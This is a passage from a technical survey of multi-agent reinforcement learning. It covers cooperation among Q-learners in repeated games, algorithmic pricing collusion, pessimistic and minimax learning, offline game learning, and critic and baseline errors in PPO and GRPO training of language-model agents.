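| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.01) |
| 0.3 | 6% (1.03) | 20% (1.06) | 86% (1.04) |
| 0.5 | 27% (1.11) | 92% (1.16) | 100% (1.07) |

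Faster learning and more exploration helped the learners escape, but their payoffs stayed far below the 2 they could have earned by cooperating. These settings also made cooperation break down sooner. Typically, the two learners' estimates diverged, one defected while the other cooperated, and a disorganized period followed. Sometimes they returned to cooperation together, and sometimes their estimates fell so low that they were trapped again.

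Random payoffs can also lead players out of mutual defection. Compte gave each player a payoff that was either high or low by chance, with the odds depending on both players' actions. When the luck was shared, a run of bad payoffs during mutual defection lowered both players' estimates for defecting at once, and both might switch to cooperating. When each player had its own luck, one would usually switch alone and meet a defector. At a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, both players cooperated in 48% of meetings with shared luck and 5% with private luck. At ε = 0.25, the figure was 6% in both cases, because more exploration stopped the players' estimates from moving together.

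Compte then biased the learners' choices without changing their estimates. A biased learner cooperates if its estimate for cooperating, plus a constant b, is higher than its estimate for defecting. The table shows the effect at a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, on a scale where endless mutual defection is worth 1.

| Bias of the first player | Bias of the second player | Both cooperate | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
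|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

A small bias helped even the player who had it, because it shortened or prevented the long periods of defection. With a larger bias of 0.08, a player kept cooperating with a rival that had learned to exploit it. Among the sizes Compte tried, a bias of 0.04 or 0.06 on both sides was an equilibrium, so neither player would gain by changing its own. With private luck, a bias of 0.04 on both sides raised the average payoff from 1.12 to 1.56. But the benefit depends on how hard it is to escape defection. When cooperating with a defector earned 0.5 instead of −0.5, the learners escaped often enough by themselves that the only equilibrium over 100,000 meetings had no bias.

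### Why studies disagree about learning rates

Bertrand and colleagues found that slow learning and little exploration favor cooperation, while Compte's slow learners never left mutual defection. The starting values largely explain the difference. Optimistic starting values lead learners to try cooperating without any exploration, so random moves only disturb the process. Learners that don't start with optimistic values need random moves to find cooperation.

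Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied how long the starting values matter in learners with separate tables and one step of memory. The learners never stopped exploring, so they never settled permanently on a policy, and the researchers instead measured the share of time spent in each one.

They predicted this share from how easily learning noise can push the learners away from each fixed point, which they measured by the smallest margin, across states, between the values of the better and worse actions. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, defecting is worth 1.5 more than cooperating when both players always defect. Under win-stay lose-shift, the smallest margin is only 0.4, since after mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 19.6. Always defecting should therefore dominate in the long run, and raising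 γ can't reverse this, because the win-stay lose-shift margin never exceeds 0.5. By this reasoning, learners with these payoffs and optimistic starting values would first learn to cooperate and later spend most of their time defecting, if they kept exploring.

Other payoffs favor cooperation. Suppose defecting against a cooperator earns 1, cooperating with a defector earns 0, mutual defection earns 0.1 and γ is 0.8. Cooperation should then dominate if mutual cooperation earns more than about 0.72 at ε = 0.1, or about 0.78 at ε = 0.2. More exploration therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain.

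Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten different starting tables for each and 200 million meetings per run. The prediction worked well for identifying when mutual defection would occur more than half the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same guess scores at most 0.5. It was much worse at identifying when mutual cooperation would occur at least half the time, scoring 0.6 to 0.7. Near the boundary, one player often cooperated while the other defected.

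At learning rates and exploration rates of 0.1 or more, the ten starting tables mostly led to the same shares of time by the end. At lower rates they often did not, even after 200 million meetings, far more than most rivals will ever have. The researchers conjecture, without proof, that starting values eventually stop mattering. They proved that the players keep returning to a certain set of policies if learning is slow enough. At γ = 0.8, the proof requires a learning rate below about 0.00003, thousands of times lower than the rates in their main simulations.

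In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) found a boundary between cooperation and defection that was the same for optimistic and pessimistic starting values, at learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. The boundary also depends on the exploration rate, and it was fitted to simulations rather than derived from a theory of the learning process.

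Players can also use exploration to exploit each other. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), two players each choose an exploration rate for a memoryless learner and receive its payoffs. The learner that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable, and exploits its opponent until the opponent discovers this too. In simulations, both players therefore tended to choose higher exploration rates than were good for them jointly, though their learners still earned more than under constant mutual defection.

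Compte notes that learners can't leave mutual defection if they update at separate random times, as in one mathematical model of memoryless learners, because they never experiment simultaneously. Conjeaud reviews work on learners that update both actions after every meeting by calculating what the other action would have earned. These learners mostly stop cooperating, because defecting earns more in every comparison.

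Some studies let exploration shrink to zero. The theory Conjeaud reviews predicts that memoryless epsilon-greedy learners will then reach mutual defection in the long run. Learners with memory can instead get stuck in a cooperative policy, and this possibility has led to a dispute about learners that set prices.

### Do pricing agents punish each other?

In a pricing game, undercutting a rival is a form of defection. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learners set prices, each remembering both prices from the previous period. As exploration declined, prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for one period, the other lowered its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned system of reward and punishment.

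Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the one that maximizes joint profit. A forced undercut produced the same drop and return, and was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. The researchers then stopped all learning and examined the finished policies.

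The rival's response did not depend on whether the seller had undercut it. When a seller was forced to raise its price, the rival lowered its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 89% of the pairs, the two policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. The sellers also did badly against a program that would cooperate until the first undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, with 77% undercutting it within four periods.

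The agreement also depended on which sellers were paired. When the researchers matched sellers from different pairs, the excess over the competitive price fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, but their sellers kept learning and partly recovered.

The central test was whether any deviation would pay. With the rival's policy fixed, the researchers calculated the most profitable plan over all future periods. It earned 17.5% more on average than what the seller was doing. They conclude that high prices last because the sellers never try the profitable deviations, which would have paid. (The sellers did undercut while they were still exploring, but their rivals were then following different policies.)

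This calculation assumes that the rival never learns. A rival that kept learning might respond to repeated undercutting by lowering its price permanently, so the gain could be smaller in practice. In five pairs trained until their policies had stabilized, the gain was 10.4%. One-period undercuts were unprofitable in nearly all pairs, so the rival's response, however it arose, does discourage them.

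Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that high prices can last without punishment. The sellers' value estimates all start at zero, and profits are never negative. If all the sellers happen to charge the high price every time while they are exploring, its estimate rises above zero, the others stay at zero, and the sellers keep charging the high price once exploration ends. They never undercut, so they never learn that undercutting pays. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance decides which price they end up with. The proof shows that lasting high prices have a positive probability, but not that they are likely. Chica and colleagues also describe tables of estimates that do lead to punishment, so learned punishment remains possible in principle.

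If the sellers kept exploring, they would keep testing whether undercutting is profitable. Meylahn and Schäfer's results suggest that cooperation can survive continued exploration for some payoffs, but their study tested two actions, while the pricing studies used fifteen prices.

### Double Q-learning in a public goods game

In the public goods study by Xie and Szolnoki, slower forgetting could explain why double Q-learners cooperated more than ordinary ones. Starting values could also have played a part. All estimates started at zero in every run, which is low for defecting because a defector's reward in this game is never negative, and the double Q-learners held on to these values for longer. The study did not vary the starting values, so their effect can't be separated from that of the correction. The players also remembered only their own last action, so they couldn't learn win-stay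 lose-shift, which depends on what the others did.

### Optimism about the action nobody takes

In Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, optimistic starting values lead to cooperation because the learners have been defecting. Their estimate for defecting falls to its true value, while their estimate for cooperating stays high until they try it. In a hawk-dove game between two learners who always yield, the untried action is fighting, so the same optimism would lead them to try fighting.

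Suppose two such learners have no memory and don't explore, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Yielding to each other earns each of them 2 per meeting, worth 20 in the long run. Both start with estimates of 23 for yielding and 21 for fighting. After 110 meetings the estimate for yielding drops below 21, so both fight and each loses 3. They then yield for 71 meetings, fight once more, and yield forever after that.

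If one of them instead starts with 18 for fighting, the other attacks alone and wins 4. Its estimate for fighting rises, so it keeps attacking. The first learner now earns nothing by yielding, and its estimate for yielding falls until it is below its estimate for fighting. It then fights back, loses 3, and returns to yielding until the same thing happens again. Under the update rule, it fights back 47 times over about 500 meetings before its estimate for fighting drops below zero. If that estimate had started below zero, the learner would never have fought back. None of the studies in this section ran this case, but the calculation shows how optimistic starting values can cause repeated fights between learners whose estimates differ only slightly at first.

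## Doubting one's own estimates and expecting the worst of others

High starting estimates led the learners in the last example into repeated fights, so low estimates might seem safer. An agent can be pessimistic about its own data or about its rival. In the first case, it lowers its estimate for any action it has seldom tried, as clipped estimators and conservative Q-learning do in different ways. In the second, it assumes that its rival will do whatever hurts it most.

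In the hawk-dove game, both kinds of pessimism favor yielding (playing dove). An agent that expects the worst of its opponent yields because yielding guarantees at least 0. An agent with pessimistic estimates usually yields too, because hawk's payoffs vary more. After ten tries of each action at the mixed equilibrium, subtracting one typical error leaves hawk at about 0.1 and dove at about 0.9. The gap is wider if the agent has played hawk less often than dove.

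The two agents behave differently when the rival always yields. The agent with pessimistic estimates starts to fight after a few recorded wins, because 4 minus a shrinking penalty soon exceeds 2. The worst-case agent keeps yielding whatever the record, so a rival that learns this can take the whole prize every time.

### Minimax-Q

The standard worst-case learner is minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). It applies to two-player zero-sum games. Its table has an entry Q(s, a, o) for each combination of state s, own action a and opponent action o.

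1. Update the entry for the actions both sides took: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].
2. Find the mix of its own actions whose average value is highest against the opponent action that hurts that mix most. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.
3. Store that worst-case value as V(s), and use the mix as the policy in s.

In rock-paper-scissors, the second step gives each action a probability of one third and a value of 0. Littman explains that judging a policy by how it does against its worst-case opponent favors conservative strategies, which can force a draw against anyone, over daring ones that win a lot against some opponents and lose a lot to others.

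Taking the minimum over the opponent's actions also offsets some of the maximization bias. Suppose both sides have the same number of actions, every entry in a state's table has a true value of 0, and the errors are independent and symmetric around 0. Swapping the players' roles and reversing all the signs gives an equally likely table with the opposite worst-case value, so the errors in the worst-case value V average zero. With the same errors, ordinary Q-learning would overestimate the state's value. The errors in V no longer average zero if the agent has more actions than its opponent.

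Littman tested the method on a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Both players move at once, and a player who walks into the other loses the ball. He compared minimax-Q with Q-learning. With each method, he trained one policy against a random player and another against a learner of its own kind, for a million steps each. He then froze each policy and trained a Q-learning challenger to beat it. The table gives the share of completed games each policy won.

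| Policy | Against a hand-written player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 76.3% | 0% |

A perfect minimax policy would break even with any challenger, so a million steps were not enough to learn one. The Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers. Littman attributes this largely to Q-learning seeking one fixed action in each state, since every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defense. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of randomizing than for the value of caution. Caution did slow play against weak opposition. All four policies won over 99% of their games against a random player, but in 100,000 steps the Q-learner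 trained on that player completed 11,300 games, while its minimax counterpart completed 6,500.

### Friends and foes

Littman pointed out that a zero-sum game leaves no room for cooperation. He later covered other games in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), where every other agent is labeled in advance as a friend or a foe. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2021) describes the learner as assuming that its friends work together to maximize its value and its foes work together to minimize it. With one foe and no friends, the rule is the same as in minimax-Q.

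In the hawk-dove game, a player that treats its rival as a foe yields, while one that treats its rival as a friend fights, because it expects the friend to yield and give it the best joint outcome for itself. Two players that treat each other as friends therefore fight in every meeting. With γ = 0.9, each values the contest at 40 but actually earns −3 per meeting, for a total value of −30. The table correctly records the −3 for a mutual fight. The error comes from the assumption about the other player, which experience does not change, and a double estimator would not correct it.

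Treating every other agent as an enemy has drawbacks in a team. Ryu and colleagues criticize M3DDPG, a version of the multi-agent method MADDPG, for training each agent's critic as though all the other agents, including allies, were choosing actions that harm that agent. Their own method shifts the allies' actions slightly in the direction that raises the agent's estimated value, and the enemies' actions in the direction that lowers it. They report that it beat M3DDPG in four games with both allies and enemies, and that the shifts shrank as training went on. They assume that the agent knows who its allies are. In a hawk-dove contest, it is unclear whether the rival is an ally, because its interests partly agree with the agent's and partly conflict.

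### A game that separates the two

Suppose two players each hold or strike, with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Other holds | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **Strike** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

This game is a stag hunt. It is an equilibrium for both players to hold, and also for both to strike. Holding is better than striking if the rival strikes less than a quarter of the time.

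Worst-case reasoning now leads the agent to strike, because the worst payoff from striking is 0 and the worst from holding is −3. Two such agents earn 0 each when they could have earned 4. The results of friend-or-foe learning also reverse, so two friends hold and two foes strike.

An agent with pessimistic estimates may well do the opposite. Suppose it has held 100 times against a rival that always held too, for an average reward of 4. It has also struck four times, and because rewards vary a little, those strikes averaged 4.5, although striking a player who holds is worth only 3. A greedy agent would strike. If the agent instead subtracts from each average a penalty of 2 divided by the square root of the number of tries, holding scores 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 and striking scores 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so it holds.

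The agent kept the peace in this case because of its history. If a rival strikes 10% of the time, holding is worth 3.3 and striking 2.7. An agent that has estimated both values correctly, but has struck 100 times and held only four, scores striking at 2.5 after the penalty and holding at 2.3. It therefore goes on striking, although a greedy agent with the same estimates would hold. Pessimism about estimates favors whatever the agent has done most. An agent trained on logs full of aggression would tend to keep attacking, and a stronger penalty would make it less likely to stop.

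If the agent has tried both actions equally often, a penalty based on the number of tries cancels out, but a penalty based on the spread of the payoffs is still larger for the action whose payoff depends more on what the rival does. Taking the minimum over several estimates has roughly the same effect as this second penalty when random payoffs cause most of the error. The action penalized more is fighting in the hawk-dove game and holding in the stag hunt, where the payoffs for holding are 7 apart and those for striking are 3 apart.

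The next table compares accurate learners with learners that try each action ten times and then subtract one typical error from each average, assuming those averages are right. It includes Compte's prisoner's dilemma from the last section, played once.

| Game | Worst-case reasoning | Accurate learner is peaceful if the rival attacks | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | Yields | More than 40% of the time | More than 26% |
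| Stag hunt | Strikes | Less than 25% of the time | Less than 14% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Never | Never |

The same penalty makes agents more peaceful in the hawk-dove game and more aggressive in the stag hunt. An agent that reasons from the worst case compares its payoffs against a rival who attacks. It chooses peace if giving way has a higher payoff than fighting back, and aggression otherwise. A penalty based on the spread of payoffs favors peace if the aggressive action's payoffs are further apart than the peaceful action's.

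These results come from arithmetic, and testing them would require running the missing experiment described earlier on both types of game. Existing experiments with cautious agents measured reward or wins, and most involved teams.

### When caution costs cooperation

In research on cooperating agents, a problem much like the stag hunt is called relative over-generalization. Agents settle for an action that does tolerably well with many partner choices over one that is best only if the partner cooperates. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with two agents who share a reward and choose among actions A, B and C. The reward is 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

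Let p be the probability that the partner chooses A. Then A is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 on average, and B and C are each worth −6p. A is better only if p is above 2/5. Agents that explore at random choose A a third of the time, so A averages −3 and B and C each average −2. Both agents learn to avoid A, and after that neither has a reason to go back to it.

All the estimates in this example are correct. A is worth −3 with a partner that picks at random, so correcting maximization bias wouldn't help. Penalizing spread would make matters worse, because A's payoffs differ by 9 and those of B and C differ by 6.

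The usual remedies make an agent optimistic about its partner. Zhu and colleagues describe three. Distributed Q-learning raises an estimate after a good result and never lowers it after a bad one. Lenient Q-learning ignores some bad results. Hysteretic Q-learning learns from every result, but at a higher rate when the result is above the estimate than when it is below.

When a hysteretic learner uses rates of 0.1 for upward corrections and 0.01 for downward ones, and its partner chooses at random, each estimate settles where the two kinds of correction balance. For A, that means 0.1 × ⅓ × (3 − Q) = 0.01 × ⅔ × (Q + 6), which gives Q = 1.5. For B and C the balance is at about −0.3. The agent now prefers A, and if its partner learns in the same way, they earn 3 each time. They coordinate because they overestimate A, whose true value with a random partner is far below 1.5.

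The same rule does harm in the hawk-dove game. Against a rival who fights half the time, fighting is worth 0.5 on average and yielding 1, but a hysteretic learner with these rates would value them at about 3.4 and 1.8, so it would fight. If its rival learned the same way and also fought, the two would need 28 fights in a row before yielding looked better, because each loss lowers the estimate by only a hundredth of the error. An ordinary learner with a rate of 0.1, starting from the same estimates, would need three. Optimism about others helps when the high payoff comes from the other side cooperating, but leads to fights in games like this one, where it comes from the other side giving in.

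Zhu and colleagues found that existing optimistic methods fell short on tasks where relative over-generalization was severe. Their method, MaxMax Q-learning, is more optimistic. Each agent learns the range of next states that could follow its action, depending on what the others do. It samples several states from that range and bases its target on the one that looks best. On a variety of cooperative tasks, the method often matched or beat the others. The argument that it can find the best joint policy assumes perfect knowledge of the environment and the values, and the method is built for environments without randomness. When rewards are random, a learner that looks only at the best possible result can't tell whether a high reward came from its partners' actions or from chance.

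### Gains from caution in StarCraft

The evidence for caution in teams comes mainly from risk-sensitive methods, which evaluate an action by its bad outcomes even when data is plentiful. *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of the possible returns, for a risk level α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

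Like worst-case reasoning, CVaR favors peace in the hawk-dove game and aggression in the stag hunt. At the mixed equilibrium of the hawk-dove game, both actions average 1.2, but the worst half of hawk's payoffs averages −1.6 and the worst half of dove's averages 0.4, so an agent with α = 0.5 yields. In the stag hunt, against a rival that strikes 20% of the time, holding averages 2.6 and striking 2.4, but the worst halves average 1.2 and 1.8, so the same agent strikes.

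RMIX builds on QMIX, the team method whose value estimates exploded in the predator task described earlier. Each agent learns a distribution of returns for each action, and a small network picks the agent's risk level, α, at each step. Qiu and colleagues proved that lowering α lowers the bias of the target, and that a low enough α turns overestimation into underestimation. They suggest that overvaluing high returns could get agents killed early in a battle.

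The researchers compared RMIX with QMIX and other baselines by training teams in six StarCraft II battle scenarios against built-in opponents, with five runs per method, and measuring how often each team won. RMIX did better than the baselines, especially where its side was outnumbered. In two scenarios the researchers also fixed the risk level at values from 0.1 to 1, and they report that RMIX still did well compared with QMIX. The highest level, α = 1, involves no caution, so part of the gain may come from learning whole distributions of returns rather than from caution. Another risk-sensitive method, whose agents learned independently, did poorly.

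In one recorded battle, six units faced 24. When one unit drew enemies away from its team, its risk level fell as the enemies cornered it. A weak unit walking alone also had a low level. Near the end, with the battle almost won, two agents had a level of 1. The agents' caution was about when and where to fight. The reward came from beating the enemy, so an agent could not have earned more by making peace, and the higher win rates are not evidence that risk-averse agents fight less.

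### Learning a game from a log

Pessimistic estimates have the strongest theoretical support when an agent must learn from fixed data. For a single agent, pessimism works if the data cover the best policy, because the penalties then have little effect on that policy's estimated value.

Cui and Du (2022) showed in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that a log of equilibrium play alone is not enough to learn the equilibrium of a game, because such a log contains no evidence about whether a player would gain by departing from the equilibrium. The log must also include play in which either player departs while the other keeps to it. This condition, unilateral coverage, is necessary and sufficient in two-player zero-sum games.

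Their proof uses two small games. Player 1 picks a row and wants a high number, and player 2 picks a column and wants a low one.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The log has plenty of data on three of the cells and none on a₂ with b₁. If the missing number is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ with b₁. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ with b₂. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two games, so any method must go wrong in at least one of them. If we measure error by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, the error is at least 0.25 in one of the games, however much data there is on the other three cells.

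Pessimism can't fill this gap. A pessimistic player assumes the value that is worse for it, so player 1 assumes 0 and plays a₁, while player 2 assumes 1 and plays b₂. The resulting payoff is 0.5, and this pair of actions is not an equilibrium of either game. Neither player can do worse than it planned for, but one of them could do better by switching actions.

When the log does meet the condition, Cui and Du's algorithm, which keeps a pessimistic estimate for each player, provably comes close to an equilibrium. Its error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The condition is much weaker than requiring the log to cover every pair of actions. If each player has ten actions and neither randomizes in the equilibrium, the log must cover 19 of the 100 pairs.

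The theory covers zero-sum games, but its unilateral coverage condition can also be applied to the stag hunt. Showing that mutual striking is an equilibrium requires logged payoffs for both players striking and for one player holding alone, but not for both holding. A log from two aggressive players can therefore satisfy the condition without showing that both could have earned 4 by holding. Moving from mutual striking to mutual holding requires both players to change at once, and the condition covers only changes by one player at a time.

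*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) adds the objection that the condition is circular, because checking whether a log covers departures from the equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. Games that aren't zero-sum may have several equilibria, and a log that is good enough for one may not be for another. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the theory to zero-sum games in which the players hold different information, and finds that this changes which data the log must contain.

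Recent work shows that explicit pessimism is not always necessary. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, studied zero-sum games in which each player is penalized for straying from a fixed reference policy. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs from logged data by least squares, without lowering them to account for uncertainty, and solves the resulting game. Under unilateral coverage, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while earlier pessimistic methods for the same kind of game guaranteed only 1/√n. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games that aren't zero-sum.

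The penalty for deviating from the reference policy has part of the effect that the penalty for thin data had, and it also preserves existing behavior. In these games, a player's best reply gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(η × payoff), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Suppose two players of the stag hunt share a reference policy that strikes 10% of the time, with η = 1. At their equilibrium, each strikes about 5% of the time. If the reference policy strikes 90% of the time instead, each player strikes 99% of the time.

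## Language-model agents trained by policy gradients

A language model that negotiates or plays a game writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution rather than comparing estimated values. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end. For example, it may be 1 if a program confirms that the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

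### How PPO and GRPO score an answer

The two most common training methods both use policy gradients and differ mainly in how they compute each token's advantage, the amount by which the outcome exceeded a baseline.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes its baseline from a critic V, usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that returns a single number. It first computes an error for each token,

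δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and then adds up this error and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0, it depends on the critic's estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, with γ = 1 and a single final reward R, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t). PPO also limits each update by ignoring further gain once a token's probability has changed by about 20%.

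GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

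Suppose a model trained with GRPO plays the hawk-dove game four times from the same prompt. It fights twice, earning 4 and −3, and yields twice, earning 2 and 0. The group mean is 0.75, so the advantages are 3.25, −3.75, 1.25 and −0.75 before they are divided by the group's standard deviation. Each payoff has equal weight in the mean, including the 4. PPO's target uses V(s_{t+1}), which estimates what the current policy will earn on average from the next state. A Q-learning target would instead use the highest estimated action value in that state. Neither GRPO nor PPO takes a maximum over estimated action values, so maximization bias in the strict sense can't arise.

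### What a wrong baseline does

A baseline can be badly wrong without pushing the policy in the wrong direction on average. Suppose an agent fights with probability p, and training adjusts a single parameter that raises p. A fight moves the parameter by (1 − p) × (payoff − b), where b is the baseline, and a yield moves it by −p × (payoff − b). Weighting these by how often each occurs, the average update is

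p(1 − p) × (hawk's average payoff − dove's average payoff)

The baseline cancels out of the average update. If the rival fights a fifth of the time and p is 0.5, the average update is 0.25 toward fighting, whether the baseline is 0 or 100. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) state in *LE CRITIQUE* that, for this to hold in general, the baseline must not depend on the token the model is about to choose. The cancellation is exact for the plain policy gradient but only approximate for PPO, because PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

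Individual updates depend on the baseline. If the critic values the contest at 5 and the agent fights and wins 4, the advantage is −1, so the update makes the agent less likely to fight even though it won. An overoptimistic critic thus discourages the action the agent just took, whereas an overoptimistic Q-value makes the agent repeat it.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a policy gradient learner can also have a version of the hot stove effect. An agent that has nearly stopped fighting receives almost no update, even if fighting has become the better choice.

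### Critics compared with real success rates

Researchers can check a critic by stopping the model partway through an answer, having it complete the answer many times, and counting how often it succeeds. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports such a test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after PPO training on math problems. The researchers took 7,680 partial answers to problems from a 2024 math competition and estimated each one's chance of success from 256 completions. The critic overestimated partial answers that were likely to fail and underestimated those that were likely to succeed.

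With λ = 1, the critic's estimates can be calculated from the advantages. The average advantage was −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones, so the critic valued them at about 0.60 and 0.77. At step 30, early in training, it had valued wrong answers at only about 0.10. A perfect critic would also produce unequal advantages if right and wrong answers weren't equally common, so the comparison with 256 completions is better evidence of an error.

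If a critic estimates a 60% chance of success for a partial answer whose true chance is 10%, a success gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.9, and a failure gets −0.6 instead of −0.1. The researchers argue that this reinforces rare successes on hard problems too little. They replaced the critic with one that spreads its prediction over 101 possible values and learns by classification. On partial answers with a less than even chance of success, the new critic's Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.121, compared with 0.296 for the ordinary critic. The model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, though the researchers don't claim that the more balanced advantages were the only cause.

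Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a related fault, which they call value flattening, in the critic of Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's real chance of success often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate hardly moved and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. They also saw flattening in FrozenLake, a small maze game, where it got worse as the maze grew.

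They trace part of the problem to the critic's training, which uses the same final reward as the target for every token. If the critic estimates 0.2 early in an answer and 0.8 after a breakthrough, and the answer turns out to be correct, the average squared error is 0.34, of which 0.09 comes from the variation between the two estimates. Predicting 0.5 throughout would lower the error to 0.25. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the true values would still have the lowest error, so a critic whose estimates stay flat has not learned well enough. Training the critic on only three well-separated points in each answer reduced its error by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer and by 21% at 90%.

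A larger critic may not estimate values more accurately. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. GPT-5 also estimated the values poorly when given too little information about the model it was judging, since the value of a partial answer depends on which model will finish it. Their own critic reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10, and receives the model's size and recent average reward as hints.

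### Bootstrapping from a faulty critic

The cancellation fails when λ is below 1, because the advantage then includes the critic's estimates of later states, and those states depend on what the model just did. Suppose the model makes a threat during a negotiation. The threat lowers the conversation's true value from 1.2 to 1, but the critic's estimate afterwards is 3. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, the threat's advantage is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 when it should be −0.2, so training makes threats more likely.

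This requires no maximum, but it has a similar effect to the actor-critic problem described earlier, in which a policy drifts toward its critic's errors. New conversations should correct the critic as threats become more common. A flat critic would correct slowly, and would give a threat little of the blame for a drop in value that it failed to register. (None of the studies above tested their critics on negotiations, so this example is an inference.)

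Wei and colleagues measured how much bootstrapping hurts in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied λ so that, for a long answer, the actual final reward had a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 in the first token's advantage. On math problems with Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO overtook the version that relied most on its critic once the batch reached 1,024 answers, but only drew level with the other two. Larger batches average out noise but not the critic's bias, so the result is consistent with bootstrapping causing a harmful bias. It doesn't show whether the critic's estimates were too high or too low.

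Critics still helped when batches were small, and helped more on longer tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against a low λ in training language models and use λ = 1. The researchers who measured miscalibration and flattening also used λ = 1. At that setting, overestimation cannot enter through bootstrapping.

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) directly tested a pessimistic value. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a model that operates a phone from screenshots, on eight tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. Some runs ended early because of outside causes such as a system crash. The standard approach is to use the critic's estimate of the missing future reward. Setting that value to zero instead led to faster learning and a higher final success rate. The researchers suggest that a predictable pessimistic bias may be safer than an unreliable estimate. Their evidence is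 a pair of training curves on a small set of tasks.

They also found that a randomly initialized critic made the policy collapse unless the critic first trained alone for a warm-up period. Starting all its estimates near 0.1 also prevented the collapse.

Zero was pessimistic in this case because it was the lowest possible reward. In the hawk-dove game, a mutual fight is worth −3, so valuing an interrupted fight at zero would be optimistic.

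### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Programs can check math answers, but for open-ended tasks developers often use a learned reward model or another language model as a judge. Unlike an error in the baseline, an error in the reward doesn't cancel. If a judge scores every fight 0.5 too high, the average update in the formula above grows by p(1 − p) × 0.5. Fighting is better when the rival fights less than 40% of the time, but with this judge it looks better up to 50%. More experience doesn't correct the mistake because the reward itself is wrong.

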